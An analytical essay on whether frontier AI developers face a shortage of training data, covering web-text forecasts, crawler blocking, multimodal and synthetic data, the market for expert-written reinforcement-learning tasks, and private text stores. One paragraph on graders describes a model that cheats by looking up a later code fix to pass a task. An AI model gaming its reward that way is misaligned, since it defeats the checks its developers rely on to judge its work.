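If the shortage had already been severe, GPT-4.5 should have fallen short of expectations. Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it had not. He said that the company could predict the improvement from a tenfold increase in computing power together with gains in efficiency, and that the model matched the prediction. His statement and the team's can both be true, because the formula above gives a loss of only 13% of the expected gain for the first tenfold increase, even if the developer finds no new text. OpenAI may also have allowed for the shortage when it made the prediction.

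Lockwood is much less impressed by the model and calls it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. He points out that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times its price for GPT-4o, for a model that was "not very interesting". But customers can find a model poor value even when its loss has fallen as predicted. Lockwood himself notes that loss isn't straightforwardly related to how good a model seems to people.

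Google's experience is harder to reconcile with a general slowdown in pretraining. In *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google’s Pretraining Prowess*, Palazzolo attributes the quality of Gemini 3 to improvements in pretraining, where she says OpenAI had recently struggled. If both companies faced the same limit on public text, Google must have found more private data, made better use of the same text or spent more computing power on it, but the public record does not show which. Still, Borgeaud described a data-limited regime within weeks of Gemini 3's release. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, does not accept that developers are running out of data.

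Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data can also slow progress without stopping it. The essay considers a future in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Models know a great deal about current techniques because people have written so much about them. When an AI invents a replacement, nobody has written about it yet, so other models have to learn it from examples that AI systems generate. Forethought expects generating these examples to take roughly the same effort for every new technique. Each step would take longer than it otherwise would, but progress could still accelerate. This argument depends on AI being able to produce good training examples, which is much less certain than the shortage of human ones.

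### Less of the web is open to crawlers

The supply side of the case is stronger if developers are losing access to text they could once collect. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, or forbid automated copying in the site's terms of service. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined both kinds of restriction in *Consent in Crisis*, the Data Provenance Initiative's study of 14,000 web domains. They selected the largest sources and a random sample from three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived copies of the sites to track how the rules had changed over time.

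In the year from 2023 to 2024, owners used robots.txt to close off about 5% of the text in C4, and more than 28% of the text from its best-maintained and most important sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. If developers lost 28% of all usable text, the crossing in Epoch's forecast would come about four and a half months earlier. If they lost 45%, it would come about eight months earlier. These calculations probably understate the effect, because owners closed off the better sources first.

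However, new restrictions do not delete old copies. C4 was crawled in 2019, and any developer that has the dataset can keep it unless a court decides otherwise. The restrictions therefore do most harm to newcomers, who never made a copy, and to every developer's supply of recent text. A frontier developer with a large archive of old crawls may lose little of its existing text but add almost nothing to it.

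In 2024, keeping AI crawlers off a website depended largely on their operators' compliance, since robots.txt is only a request. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also began testing a system that lets site owners charge AI crawlers for each visit. Cloudflare blocks crawlers at the network level, so it can stop even those that ignore robots.txt, provided it can recognise them. Owners can still let a crawler in, so some of this text will remain available to developers that pay.

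Pages written by AI make the remaining supply harder to measure. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detection program on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl in 2025 and classed about half of the most recent ones as mainly machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, but if the true share is close to that, the number of new pages greatly overstates the amount of new human writing. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, could help developers filter these pages out. But gdymind, in notes from a question-and-answer session on training language models, reports that there are too many models, some with watermarks and some without.

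### Scarcity in Chinese

The worldwide total is also divided unevenly among languages. About a fifth of the world's internet users are in China, but according to Common Crawl's statistics, only about 5% of its pages are in Chinese, while more than 40% are in English. One reason is that much Chinese writing appears in apps such as WeChat, which outside crawlers cannot access.

If Chinese also makes up 5% of Epoch's effective stock, there are about 15 trillion tokens of Chinese text, the size of Llama 3's entire training set. Epoch's method would then have put the crossing in mid-2024 for a developer that trained only on Chinese. The 15 trillion figure could easily be too low, because Epoch measured the web through Google's index. Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, so the index may well miss many Chinese pages.

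Chinese developers also train on English, and a model can learn chemistry or programming in one language and use it in another. The shortage matters most for knowledge recorded mainly in Chinese, such as local law and regional history. Tencent, which runs WeChat, can access far more of this text than a foreign developer can, subject to its users' privacy.

A model may be weak in a language for another reason. According to gdymind's notes, pretraining is like a zero-sum game between languages and types of data. If so, adding Chinese text means training on less of something else. A developer that faces this choice has more text than it can use, and is limited most by the size of the model or the training budget.

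## The case that private and generated data remove the limit

Public text is a small part of what people record. They also take photographs, make videos, message each other and fill company databases, and AI developers already train on some of this material. A capable model can also write new training exercises, and in some subjects it can check the answers. A forecast that counts only public text therefore leaves out most of what developers might use, and the date it gives for data running out could pass without much effect on their models.

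This argument holds if even one of the other sources works. If models learn little from video, private archives or model-written text may still fill the gap, and developers have time and a lot of money to find out. Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning might let progress continue past the limit on public text.

### Records that organisations hold

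OpenMined is a non-profit foundation that wants to create a public network for non-public information. It accepts that developers have already taken the easily obtained material from the web, but argues that plenty of data remains and that the difficulty is getting acceptable access to it. A model that helps doctors, for example, would need clinical records, genetic tests and readings from wearable devices, which are split among hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients. OpenMined worries that developers will obtain such data through surveillance and that a few companies will control it. It is building networks that let owners share data with privacy protections, so it has a stake in the claim that access is the real problem.

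OpenMined estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that the rest exceeds 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes) and doubles every two years. OpenMined gives no method for the estimate, but the percentage is very likely true, because the text of the whole indexed web would be only about a millionth of 1% of 180 zettabytes. However, a count of bytes mostly measures large files. An hour of high-definition video takes up about a gigabyte, the same space as 250 million tokens of plain text, but contains at most 18,000 tokens of speech.

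OpenMined also counts data that a model uses without training on it. A company can let a model search its files whenever an employee asks a question, which makes the product more useful but leaves the model unchanged. OpenMined sees the industry turning from ever-larger models to practical products, partly because there are no more large stores of web data to train larger models on. OpenMined thus comes close to conceding that pretraining is short of text. It disagrees with the pessimists mainly over whether AI will stop improving, and hospital or laboratory records could well help AI keep improving, at least in medicine and science.

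### Counting pictures as text

The most detailed calculation of what other data could add is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024. It examines whether training computation could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest run would then take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, and would need about 820 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI put the usable text at about 500 trillion tokens, more than the 300 trillion in the main forecast, because it assumed that the loss from filtering and the gain from repetition cancel out. That is enough for a run of 8 × 10²⁸ operations, so text alone could not support the largest run.

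Epoch AI first estimated how much video and how many images exist, to see how much they could add to the supply of training data. It estimated that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion seconds of video, based on YouTube's approximately 14 billion videos, which averaged a little over ten minutes each. It estimated a stock of about 10 trillion images, based on the roughly one trillion photographs people take each year.

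Epoch AI then converted these into "token equivalents", the amount of text that would carry as much information. One efficient method encodes a small picture as 32 codes, each carrying 11 bits of information. A typical text token carries 16 bits, so the picture is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Epoch AI used the same rate for a second of video. Twenty trillion images and seconds of video at 22 tokens each come to 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. Audio might add another 50 to 100 trillion.

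Epoch AI calls the rate of 22 "an extremely rough guess", with a range of 2 to 290. Across that range, all the world's images and video would add between 40 trillion and 5,800 trillion tokens. After including the other uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated an 80% interval of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030.

To illustrate the upper end, Epoch AI started with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. It doubled the total for growth by 2030, discarded 80% as low-quality and assumed that the rest would be used for training ten times. This gives 24,000 trillion tokens, but only if a model learns as much from the tenth pass as from the first. Villalobos and colleagues cap repetition at a factor of five, which would lower the result to 12,000 trillion.

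The table compares the training runs that this much data would support with the other limits that Epoch AI examined.

| Possible limit | Largest training run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, without synthetic text | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

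Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit growth first and chips second. If so, developers would have enough data for any training run they had the power and chips to carry out. But the margin is thin, because at the central values text, images and video together come to 940 trillion tokens, enough for a run only about a third larger than the one projected for 2030. Images and video add about eleven months of growth compared with text alone. Epoch AI also suggested that images and video might each contribute as much as text, which would allow runs ten times larger. That would require three times as much data as text alone provides, but in Epoch AI's central figures, adding images and video slightly less than doubles the amount.

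### Buying data with computing power

Synthetic data could push the limit back much further. Epoch AI left it out of the range because the evidence was mixed, but Epoch thought it might allow scaling to continue indefinitely. The main reason for optimism is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can write many answers and keep the best.

Generating training text appears to take surprisingly little computing power. A developer might want to train a new model on text written by its old one, using ten times the computing power it used to train the old model. Working through a problem step by step takes a model about ten times as much computation, and Epoch AI found that this improves its answers about as much as training it with ten times the computing power. The old model could therefore write text about as good as the new model's by working step by step.

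Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an old model with *N* parameters that works step by step needs about 20*N* operations for each token of finished text. At the Chinchilla ratio, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. Training it takes six operations per parameter for each token, or about 19*N* operations per token. Generating the text takes about as much computing power as training on it, so the total the developer needs doubles. With computing power growing fourfold a year, a developer could cover that increase in six months.

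DeepMind once used far more than that on generated data. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, it used roughly 100 times as much computation on simulated games as on training the model. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most writing lacks. Epoch AI also warned that the benefit of extra computation usually levels off after a ten- to hundredfold increase, and in 2024 it had not yet seen the method succeed at the scale of frontier pretraining. Experiments are needed to determine whether models learn as well from model-written text as from human text.

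### Later estimates

In its later report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI says developers may use up human-written public text before 2030 but expects them to still have enough data. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more. Training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would take about two years and four months to grow tenfold, so a tenfold larger stock would move the date when training sets match it from 2028 to 2030.

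The later estimate is much larger than the one from 2024 because Epoch AI based it on how current models encode images, not because anyone found more images. The number of tokens per image varies widely between models. Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, uses 1,024. At that rate, the 10 trillion images counted in 2024 would come to about 10,000 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion, but a model would learn nothing more from them.

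According to Epoch AI, more pictures will extend the growth of training sets only if they improve valuable abilities in proportion. The report offers better support for the case for synthetic data. DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. From these, the model generated trillions of tokens during reinforcement learning, or roughly 100,000 for each human-written token.

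Estimates of the amount of video also vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues attributed 1,350 trillion tokens to video, which implies 45 trillion seconds, four and a half times the figure in Epoch AI's other 2024 calculation. The top of the range in the second International AI Safety Report is higher still, but the training runs it considers possible by 2030 would not need any video, because by Epoch's estimate there is enough usable text for them.

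### What an image token can teach

Some of the pictures in these totals are not available for training. The figure of 10 trillion images is based on the number of photographs people take, many of which stay on phones or in private accounts. If only a tenth were available to developers, the images would add 22 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion.

Even available pictures may be a poor substitute for text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More Than Seeing* with pairs of models at six sizes. Both models in each pair trained on the same 250 billion tokens of plain text and the same captions and illustrated documents, but one received blank placeholders instead of the images. The Chinchilla formula suggests that if the images had been as useful as another 50 billion tokens of ordinary text, they would have reduced the loss on plain text by about 0.4%. The paired models' losses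 never differed by more than 0.13%, and the models without images did very slightly better on average.

The images did help the models predict the text that accompanied them, and this advantage grew from about 3.6% to 8.1% as Wu and colleagues increased the computing power. In their largest model, images also improved some kinds of spatial reasoning, such as navigation, in tasks written entirely in words. Pictures may therefore help a lot if a developer wants a model that can find its way around a building, but they probably help much less if it wants a model that is better at legal work. The largest model used only 3 billion parameters at a time, and much larger ones may transfer more from pictures to language.

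Video gave a similar result in a larger experiment. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other material. Adding video without captions left predictions of web text about as accurate as before, or slightly better. Adding captioned images made them slightly worse, and all the mixtures did somewhat worse than text alone on a separate collection of notes. A developer can therefore add video to teach visual skills with little or no harm to text prediction, but another 520 billion tokens of fresh text would normally have clearly improved it.

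Tong and colleagues also found that learning from images takes significantly more data than learning from text. Epoch AI's conversion of tokens into training runs assumes 20 tokens per parameter for all data. If visual training needs more, the same stock of images supports a smaller run. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) similarly found that the best division of computing power between model size and data differed between language and visual tasks, so a single ratio for both is at best a rough average.

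Transcripts avoid the problem because they are already text, but there are not enough of them. Epoch AI cites an index of 143 million podcast episodes totaling about 350 billion seconds. At three tokens a second, transcribing them all would yield about a trillion tokens, a fifteenth of Llama 3's training set. If people talked without pause through all 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would come to 30 trillion tokens, much of it chatter or repetition.

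### Two answers from Google

At NeurIPS in December 2025, someone asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whether developers were running out of pretraining data. According to an attendee's notes, Dean did not quite believe they were, because Gemini trained on only a portion of the available video. That same month, his colleague Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led Gemini 3's pretraining, said data was becoming limited.

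The claims that a developer has plenty of data left and that its data is limited can both be true. Suppose a developer has 30 trillion tokens of good text, video equivalent to 200 trillion tokens, and enough computing power to train on 60 trillion. It uses all the text and 30 trillion tokens of video, which leaves 170 trillion tokens of video unused. Its chief scientist can truthfully make the first claim because of the unused video, and its head of pretraining can truthfully make the second because they would gladly swap the video used in training for another 30 trillion tokens of text.

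The unused video is weak evidence against a shortage. If training on more video improved Gemini as much as spending the same computation on good text, a company short of text would keep adding video until that ran out too. Google may have left video unused because it lacked the computing power or the rights, or because the remaining video was repetitive. The notes do not include Dean's reason, but they record that his team spent a lot of time on filtering, which suggests he did not consider all the data equally useful.

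Dean also said Gemini 3 came from many small ideas, each contributing perhaps 3% to 8%. Fifteen improvements of 5% compound to a factor of about two, which may help explain how Google got a much better model from pretraining while Borgeaud was describing a limit on data.

Borgeaud's statement is the better guide to the supply of text, because Dean's example was video. Dean's answer also fits Google better than other developers, because Google owns YouTube. Epoch AI based its count of the world's video on that platform, and Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable archive. Other companies can obtain some of this material. Tong and colleagues, who worked at Meta and New York University, included YouTube videos in their training data, but a research experiment needs far less video than a frontier model would.

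## The case that the limit has moved to data that must be paid for

Google's competitors don't own YouTube, but they can buy made-to-order training data from a fast-growing industry. On the third view, developers have already collected the free data, and the rest takes money and effort to collect. If so, models will improve in each field about as fast as developers can collect data on it.

### DePue's argument

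Will DePue makes the fullest version of this case in his July 2026 essay, *A Stargate for Data*. He wants a data effort on the same scale as Stargate, a giant data-centre project.

DePue regards the web as a one-time gift. People spent decades writing and uploading material for their own reasons, and it happened to suit language models. He estimates that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of useful text, as Epoch does, and thinks it adds too little good writing to keep up with demand. Reinforcement learning eased the shortage somewhat because the web also held math and programming problems with checkable answers, but he says the hard ones are running out too.

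His next premise is that the missing knowledge sits in organisations and in people's heads. An experienced insurance clerk, for example, knows which odd claims to query but has probably never written this down. Forethought separates three kinds of shortage: too little data of a familiar kind (quantity), too few examples of really good work (quality), and no data on some skill (coverage). DePue worries mostly about coverage, arguing that even a very efficient learner can't learn from a record that doesn't exist.

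Buying this knowledge or having people write it down is expensive. DePue estimates, without giving a source, that developers already pay outside vendors about $7 billion a year, not counting the cost of their own data teams. He forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, because he thinks data matters as much as computing power and developers will come to spend accordingly. He considers growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable". Reaching $100 billion would take a fourteenfold increase, which means spending would nearly double every year for four years.

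The last premise, and the one most open to doubt, is that pretraining and reinforcement learning, with minor improvements, are good enough to automate most office work once the data exists. If so, automation will proceed at the speed of data collection. But if training on accounting also made a model much better at tax law, developers could skip much of the collecting. The little evidence available favours DePue, though it consists of informed impressions rather than measurements. One founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics tasks doesn't carry over well to other abilities, and Forethought thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still generalise fairly little.

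DePue also expects extra data to become more valuable as models improve. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A dataset that covers a few rare cases can therefore be worth a lot to a developer whose model is nearly good enough.

DePue knows the buyers' side of this market. Briefly's *A star OpenAI engineer says he's starting a new team* reports that he returned to OpenAI after a long break to pursue a high-risk route to superintelligence. He recommends data-labelling companies as a bet on AI that can do most human work but is not yet superintelligent. He does not say in the essay who employs him or whether he owns shares in them, so readers can't tell whether he would profit if others took his advice.

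### How an expert-made task works

Much of the money goes to reinforcement learning (RL) tasks. For their January 2026 article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from frontier developers, smaller AI companies and start-ups that build RL environments. The start-ups have an interest in describing their product as essential.

One environment in Barber and Denain's article is an imitation of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial firms use to look up market data. A task might be to find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list, and the grader compares the model's figures with the correct ones. A vendor that has built an imitation of a program such as Excel can write hundreds of tasks for it. Programming environments often have only one task each, because setting up another code repository is cheap.

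The arithmetic of GRPO, a common training method, shows why a task must be neither too easy nor too hard. The model attempts the same task many times, and GRPO compares each score with the average for the group. In its simplest form, the signal from attempt *i* is:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

Here *r*ᵢ is the score for that attempt and *r̄* is the average. If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so training makes the successful approach more likely. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, every score equals the average, so every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the 64 attempts the developer paid for.

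Hard tasks therefore use a lot of computing power. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 15% in 8 attempts, 73% in 64 and 92% in 128.

Tasks also stop being useful as models improve, so a developer has to keep buying harder ones. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. It is hard to predict how long a task will stay useful. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems for the vendor Surge that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but when he gives them to the latest ChatGPT, he gets the answer in half an hour.

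### What $1 billion buys

In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Most interviewees who discussed prices with Barber and Denain said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks at $20,000. Training on a task costs about $2,400 in computing power, according to Mechanize, which builds RL environments. The table uses this figure for all three prices, although complex tasks probably need more computing power.

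| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Computing cost of training on them | Share of a $19 billion computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion | 63% |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | 6% |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $0.12 billion | 0.6% |

Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. A billion dollars spent on tasks is about a twentieth of that. But if the tasks were cheap, training on them would take up most of the computing budget, so a developer would run short of computing power long before money for tasks.

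The environments may cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000. One interviewee had heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. If 300 tasks share the Slack copy, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each task.

Most of the price goes to paying for people's time. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The contractors earn $111 an hour on average, according to Dagens PS. At those rates, a $2,000 task pays for 12 hours of expert work, and a $200 task pays for little more than one. The whole billion pays for 6 million hours, or about 3,000 people working full time for a year.

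The cost of computing power also explains why developers don't just buy the cheapest tasks. Suppose one vendor charges $500 per task and 60% of its tasks are usable, while another charges $1,500 and 95% are usable. If the developer finds the bad tasks only by training on them, each usable task costs about $4,800 from the first vendor and $4,100 from the second, including computing power.

### Spending by late 2026

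Vendors' revenues have grown quickly. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Gross revenue includes the contractors' pay, so it is a fair measure of what customers spend.

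Sacra (2026), which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June and $3 billion at the end of October. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave the same $3 billion figure and said the company had made $250 million in sales in its most recent month (NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*). An annualised figure is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so actual revenue for 2026 will be well below $3 billion. Investors evidently expect the growth to last. On 10 November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025 (CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

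Mercor's competitors are growing too. Micro1's annualised gross revenue has reached $500 million, up from $100 million eight months earlier, and Handshake's is more than $1 billion, according to Inc. Russia, citing a TechCrunch report. Surge has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS. With Mercor's $3 billion, the total is at least $5.5 billion a year, before counting Scale AI, Turing and many smaller vendors. DePue's $7 billion is therefore plausible for July and may well be too low for November.

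Other estimates are much higher. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature, cites investors and industry insiders who put that year's spending at more than $10 billion, nearly all of it by about five companies. Their figure must include more than payments to vendors like Mercor, which took in only about $360 million that year. The highest estimate, from a talk by Sean Cai in AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), is $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each developer. For five developers, that is at least $50 billion, about nine times the total vendor revenue calculated above. Cai didn't establish what his figure includes. If it is right, most of the money must go to something other than those vendors, perhaps in-house teams and archives.

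Vendor revenue will also become a poorer guide to what frontier developers spend. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as banks and other large firms pay to test and train their own AI systems.

### What the exclusivity premium means

A developer that wants exclusive use of a task pays four to five times the usual price. If the $200 to $2,000 range describes shared tasks, a billion dollars would buy only 100,000 to a million exclusive tasks at five times the price.

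The premium for exclusivity mostly makes up for lost sales rather than reflecting scarcity. For example, five developers might each want 100,000 tasks of the same kind, priced per task at $1,000 shared or $5,000 exclusive. If they share, the vendor writes 100,000 tasks, sells each one five times and earns $500 million. If each buys exclusive tasks, vendors must write 500,000 tasks and earn $2.5 billion. Either way, vendors earn $5,000 for every task they write. A premium of four to five times is about what one would expect in a market with roughly five large buyers.

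Exclusivity does make experts scarcer, because in this example they do five times as much work to teach five models the same skill. Shared data can be very profitable by comparison. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80% to 90% on ready-made datasets that it can sell to several customers. DePue still expects developers to move towards exclusive data and their models to diverge as a result.

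### Scarce or merely expensive

If expert-made data limits progress, it is odd that developers spend so little on it. A developer might spend $1 billion on tasks and $19 billion on computing power. A sensible company moves money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on either brings the same improvement. Another $100 million would then help about as much whether it bought 10% more tasks or roughly 0.5% more computing power. If 10% more tasks would help so little, a lack of tasks would hardly be limiting the developer.

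That reasoning assumes that the developer can buy more good tasks at the current price. If it can, and it thinks tasks are what its models need most, it can nearly double its supply by giving up 5% of its computing power. DePue's view is much more convincing if the extra tasks are bad or aren't for sale at that price, because the small share of spending on tasks would then only reflect a shortage of good ones to buy.

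Money clearly does not hold back the richest developers, but it matters more to others. The six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That is about $83 million each, enough for some 40,000 tasks at $2,000 per task. They also buy data in China, where prices are similar. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅, reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete work process. The offers were high enough to tempt the founder of a profitable app to sell his users' data.

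It is less clear whether experts are scarce. Foody says developers want three to four times as much as Mercor can supply, but as chief executive of a company that has been raising money, he has good reason to say so. His other figures suggest that plenty of people are available. Mercor has more than 100,000 experts in its network and pays them over $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that buys about 36,000 hours, or about 22 minutes a day for each expert. A doctor who works for Mercor said the hourly rate matched his medical pay. If developers were desperate for doctors, the rate would probably be higher.

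Bianet's *Humans in the machine* likewise describes a market with no general shortage of applicants. People with doctorates fail to get contracts, and Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its talent pool. One contractor said that the workforce on her project tripled soon after she joined, while the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. But the acceptance rate would also be low if few applicants were good enough. As models improve, fewer people can write a problem that a model can't already solve, so there could be a shortage of the most skilled people even with 100,000 signed up.

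Reliable graders are harder to obtain. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 2% of attempts and tricks the grader in another 3%, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the code. Three of every five rewarded attempts are cheating, so training teaches the model to cheat. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to such tricks was the most important quality of a task and took many rounds of testing to achieve. Some good work is also hard to grade. For example, many programs may pass the same tests even though a few are much better designed.

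Graders can also reject correct work. 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, after an audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is probably lower. Still, people had checked this set by hand before releasing it, and a vendor under pressure to deliver thousands of tasks a month is unlikely to do better.

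The scarcest people may be the ones who organise the work. One founder said finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and controlling quality is hard. Supervisors have to keep contractors motivated, check their work and make sure they don't hand in chatbot-written answers. Another founder said the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality.

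Mercor's accounts also support this view. The company's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If experts were the scarce input, they should have been able to demand a growing share of the revenue, which would have lowered the margin. A rising margin would be expected if customers were paying for organisation and quality control, though Mercor may also have started selling more profitable products.

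According to 虎嗅, Chinese developers have also become more careful and now calculate the return on the data they buy. They train a model with and without a vendor's data to see whether it helps, and they have blacklisted vendors that delivered poor data. They would not need to do this if all expert-written data were good enough.

The shortage is therefore mainly of properly checked tasks, and money relieves it only gradually, as vendors learn to manage more people. It seems to be easing. Sacra estimates that Mercor's sales rose by half between June and October, although higher prices may explain part of the rise. AI models are probably helping too. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running them as on its employees' salaries (PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026)), presumably in part to draft and check tasks. At the prices above, even $100 billion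 a year spent entirely on expert work would employ about 300,000 people full time. Enough professionals exist, but no vendor has yet shown that it can check the work of that many people.

### If models learned more from less

All this spending could be temporary. DePue himself says a model may need hundreds of textbooks to learn what a person learns from one. If developers closed that gap, they would need far fewer expert-made examples.

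Forethought expects the AI systems that take over AI research to close this gap by inventing a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. The method that produced a champion at chess also produced one at Go, even though a model trained on chess is no good at Go. A better method found in a data centre should likewise work in offices and factories. Developers could then collect the examples they need in a few months instead of years or decades.

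But developers have to build those AI researchers first, and Forethought thinks a lack of data could plausibly delay them. Plenty of code is available to learn from, but very little material shows how a good researcher decides what to try next. Developers might have to record human researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. The need for paid data could therefore limit progress until AI makes such data unnecessary, which is close to what DePue expects.

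Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, makes a related objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models will soon be able to learn such skills on the job, as a new employee does, Patel sees no point in building those skills in beforehand. The objection is sound for purchases meant to pay off over many years, but it has less force for a task that a developer buys and discards within six months. However, introducing a debate in *Ryan Greenblatt* (August 2026), Patel wrote that he thinks expert data underlies most of today's AI progress.

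Learning on the job would also change who controls the data. A model working in a bank's loan department could pick up the undocumented know-how that DePue wants to collect, and the developer wouldn't have to pay anyone to write it down. But the bank would still have to give the model access, and could insist that whatever the model learned stayed with the bank. The developer could then sell the bank a better product, but would get no new data for its next model.

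More efficient learning need not reduce spending. If a developer needs 50,000 tasks at $2,000 each to cover one occupation, $1 billion covers ten occupations. If its models learned ten times as much from each task, the same money would cover a hundred. The developer might well keep spending $1 billion to cover more occupations, but a shortage of tasks would limit it much less.

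## How large private holdings are and how much of them can be used

Developers have to pay people to write custom tasks, but a great deal of private text already exists in posts, messages, e-mails, questions to chatbots, books and office records. The companies that store this text could train on it at little extra cost. Much less of it is legally available for training, and only a few kinds have improved a model in a published test.

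### Posts on closed platforms

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text sits on platforms that mostly require a login. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who each write an average of one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month. That comes to about 7 trillion tokens a year, which they round up to 10 trillion, or 100 trillion over ten years. Similar arithmetic gives 17 trillion tokens for Twitter (now X) and 8 trillion for Instagram.

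They then used web traffic to scale these figures up to all platforms. Facebook receives 3.6% of traffic, so if every site held as much text per visit as Facebook, the total would be about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion starting from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit, a public forum they included as a check. The geometric mean of the four is 760 trillion, which is on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion).

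The highest of these results is more than 20 times the lowest. A video site or an online shop also probably collects much less writing per visit than Facebook. The estimate of 125 trillion tokens on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter is more reliable. Meta owns the first two, so it may hold about 108 trillion tokens of posts and comments.

If a fifth of Meta's text were good enough to train on, as Epoch assumes for the web, the company would have about 20 trillion usable tokens. The true share is probably lower, because social media posts tend to be too short to teach a model to follow a longer argument. The average tweet has about seven tokens, and the average Instagram caption has 8 to 16.

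### Private messages and e-mail

In 2020, Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day, and a sample of 6 million WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues convert this to 4.5 tokens per message, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year and a total stock of more than a quadrillion. But they multiplied by their rate of 0.8 words per token instead of dividing by it. The correct figures are about seven tokens per message and 260 trillion tokens a year.

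Meta can't read most of the messages sent through WhatsApp and Messenger. WhatsApp has encrypted messages end to end since 2016, and Messenger began doing so by default in December 2023, so only users' devices hold a readable copy. More than a quadrillion tokens may have passed through the apps without leaving Meta an archive to train on. Tencent has better access to WeChat messages because the app does not use end-to-end encryption.

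E-mail is probably a larger store. People and companies receive about 300 billion e-mails a day. If a tenth of them are unique and those average 50 words, a year's unique e-mails contain about 625 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues compare this one-year figure with the whole stock of text on closed platforms, but ten years of e-mail would come to about 6,000 trillion tokens. E-mail providers can usually read what they store, so the main obstacle is permission. Google said in November 2025 that it does not train its Gemini models on the content of Gmail.

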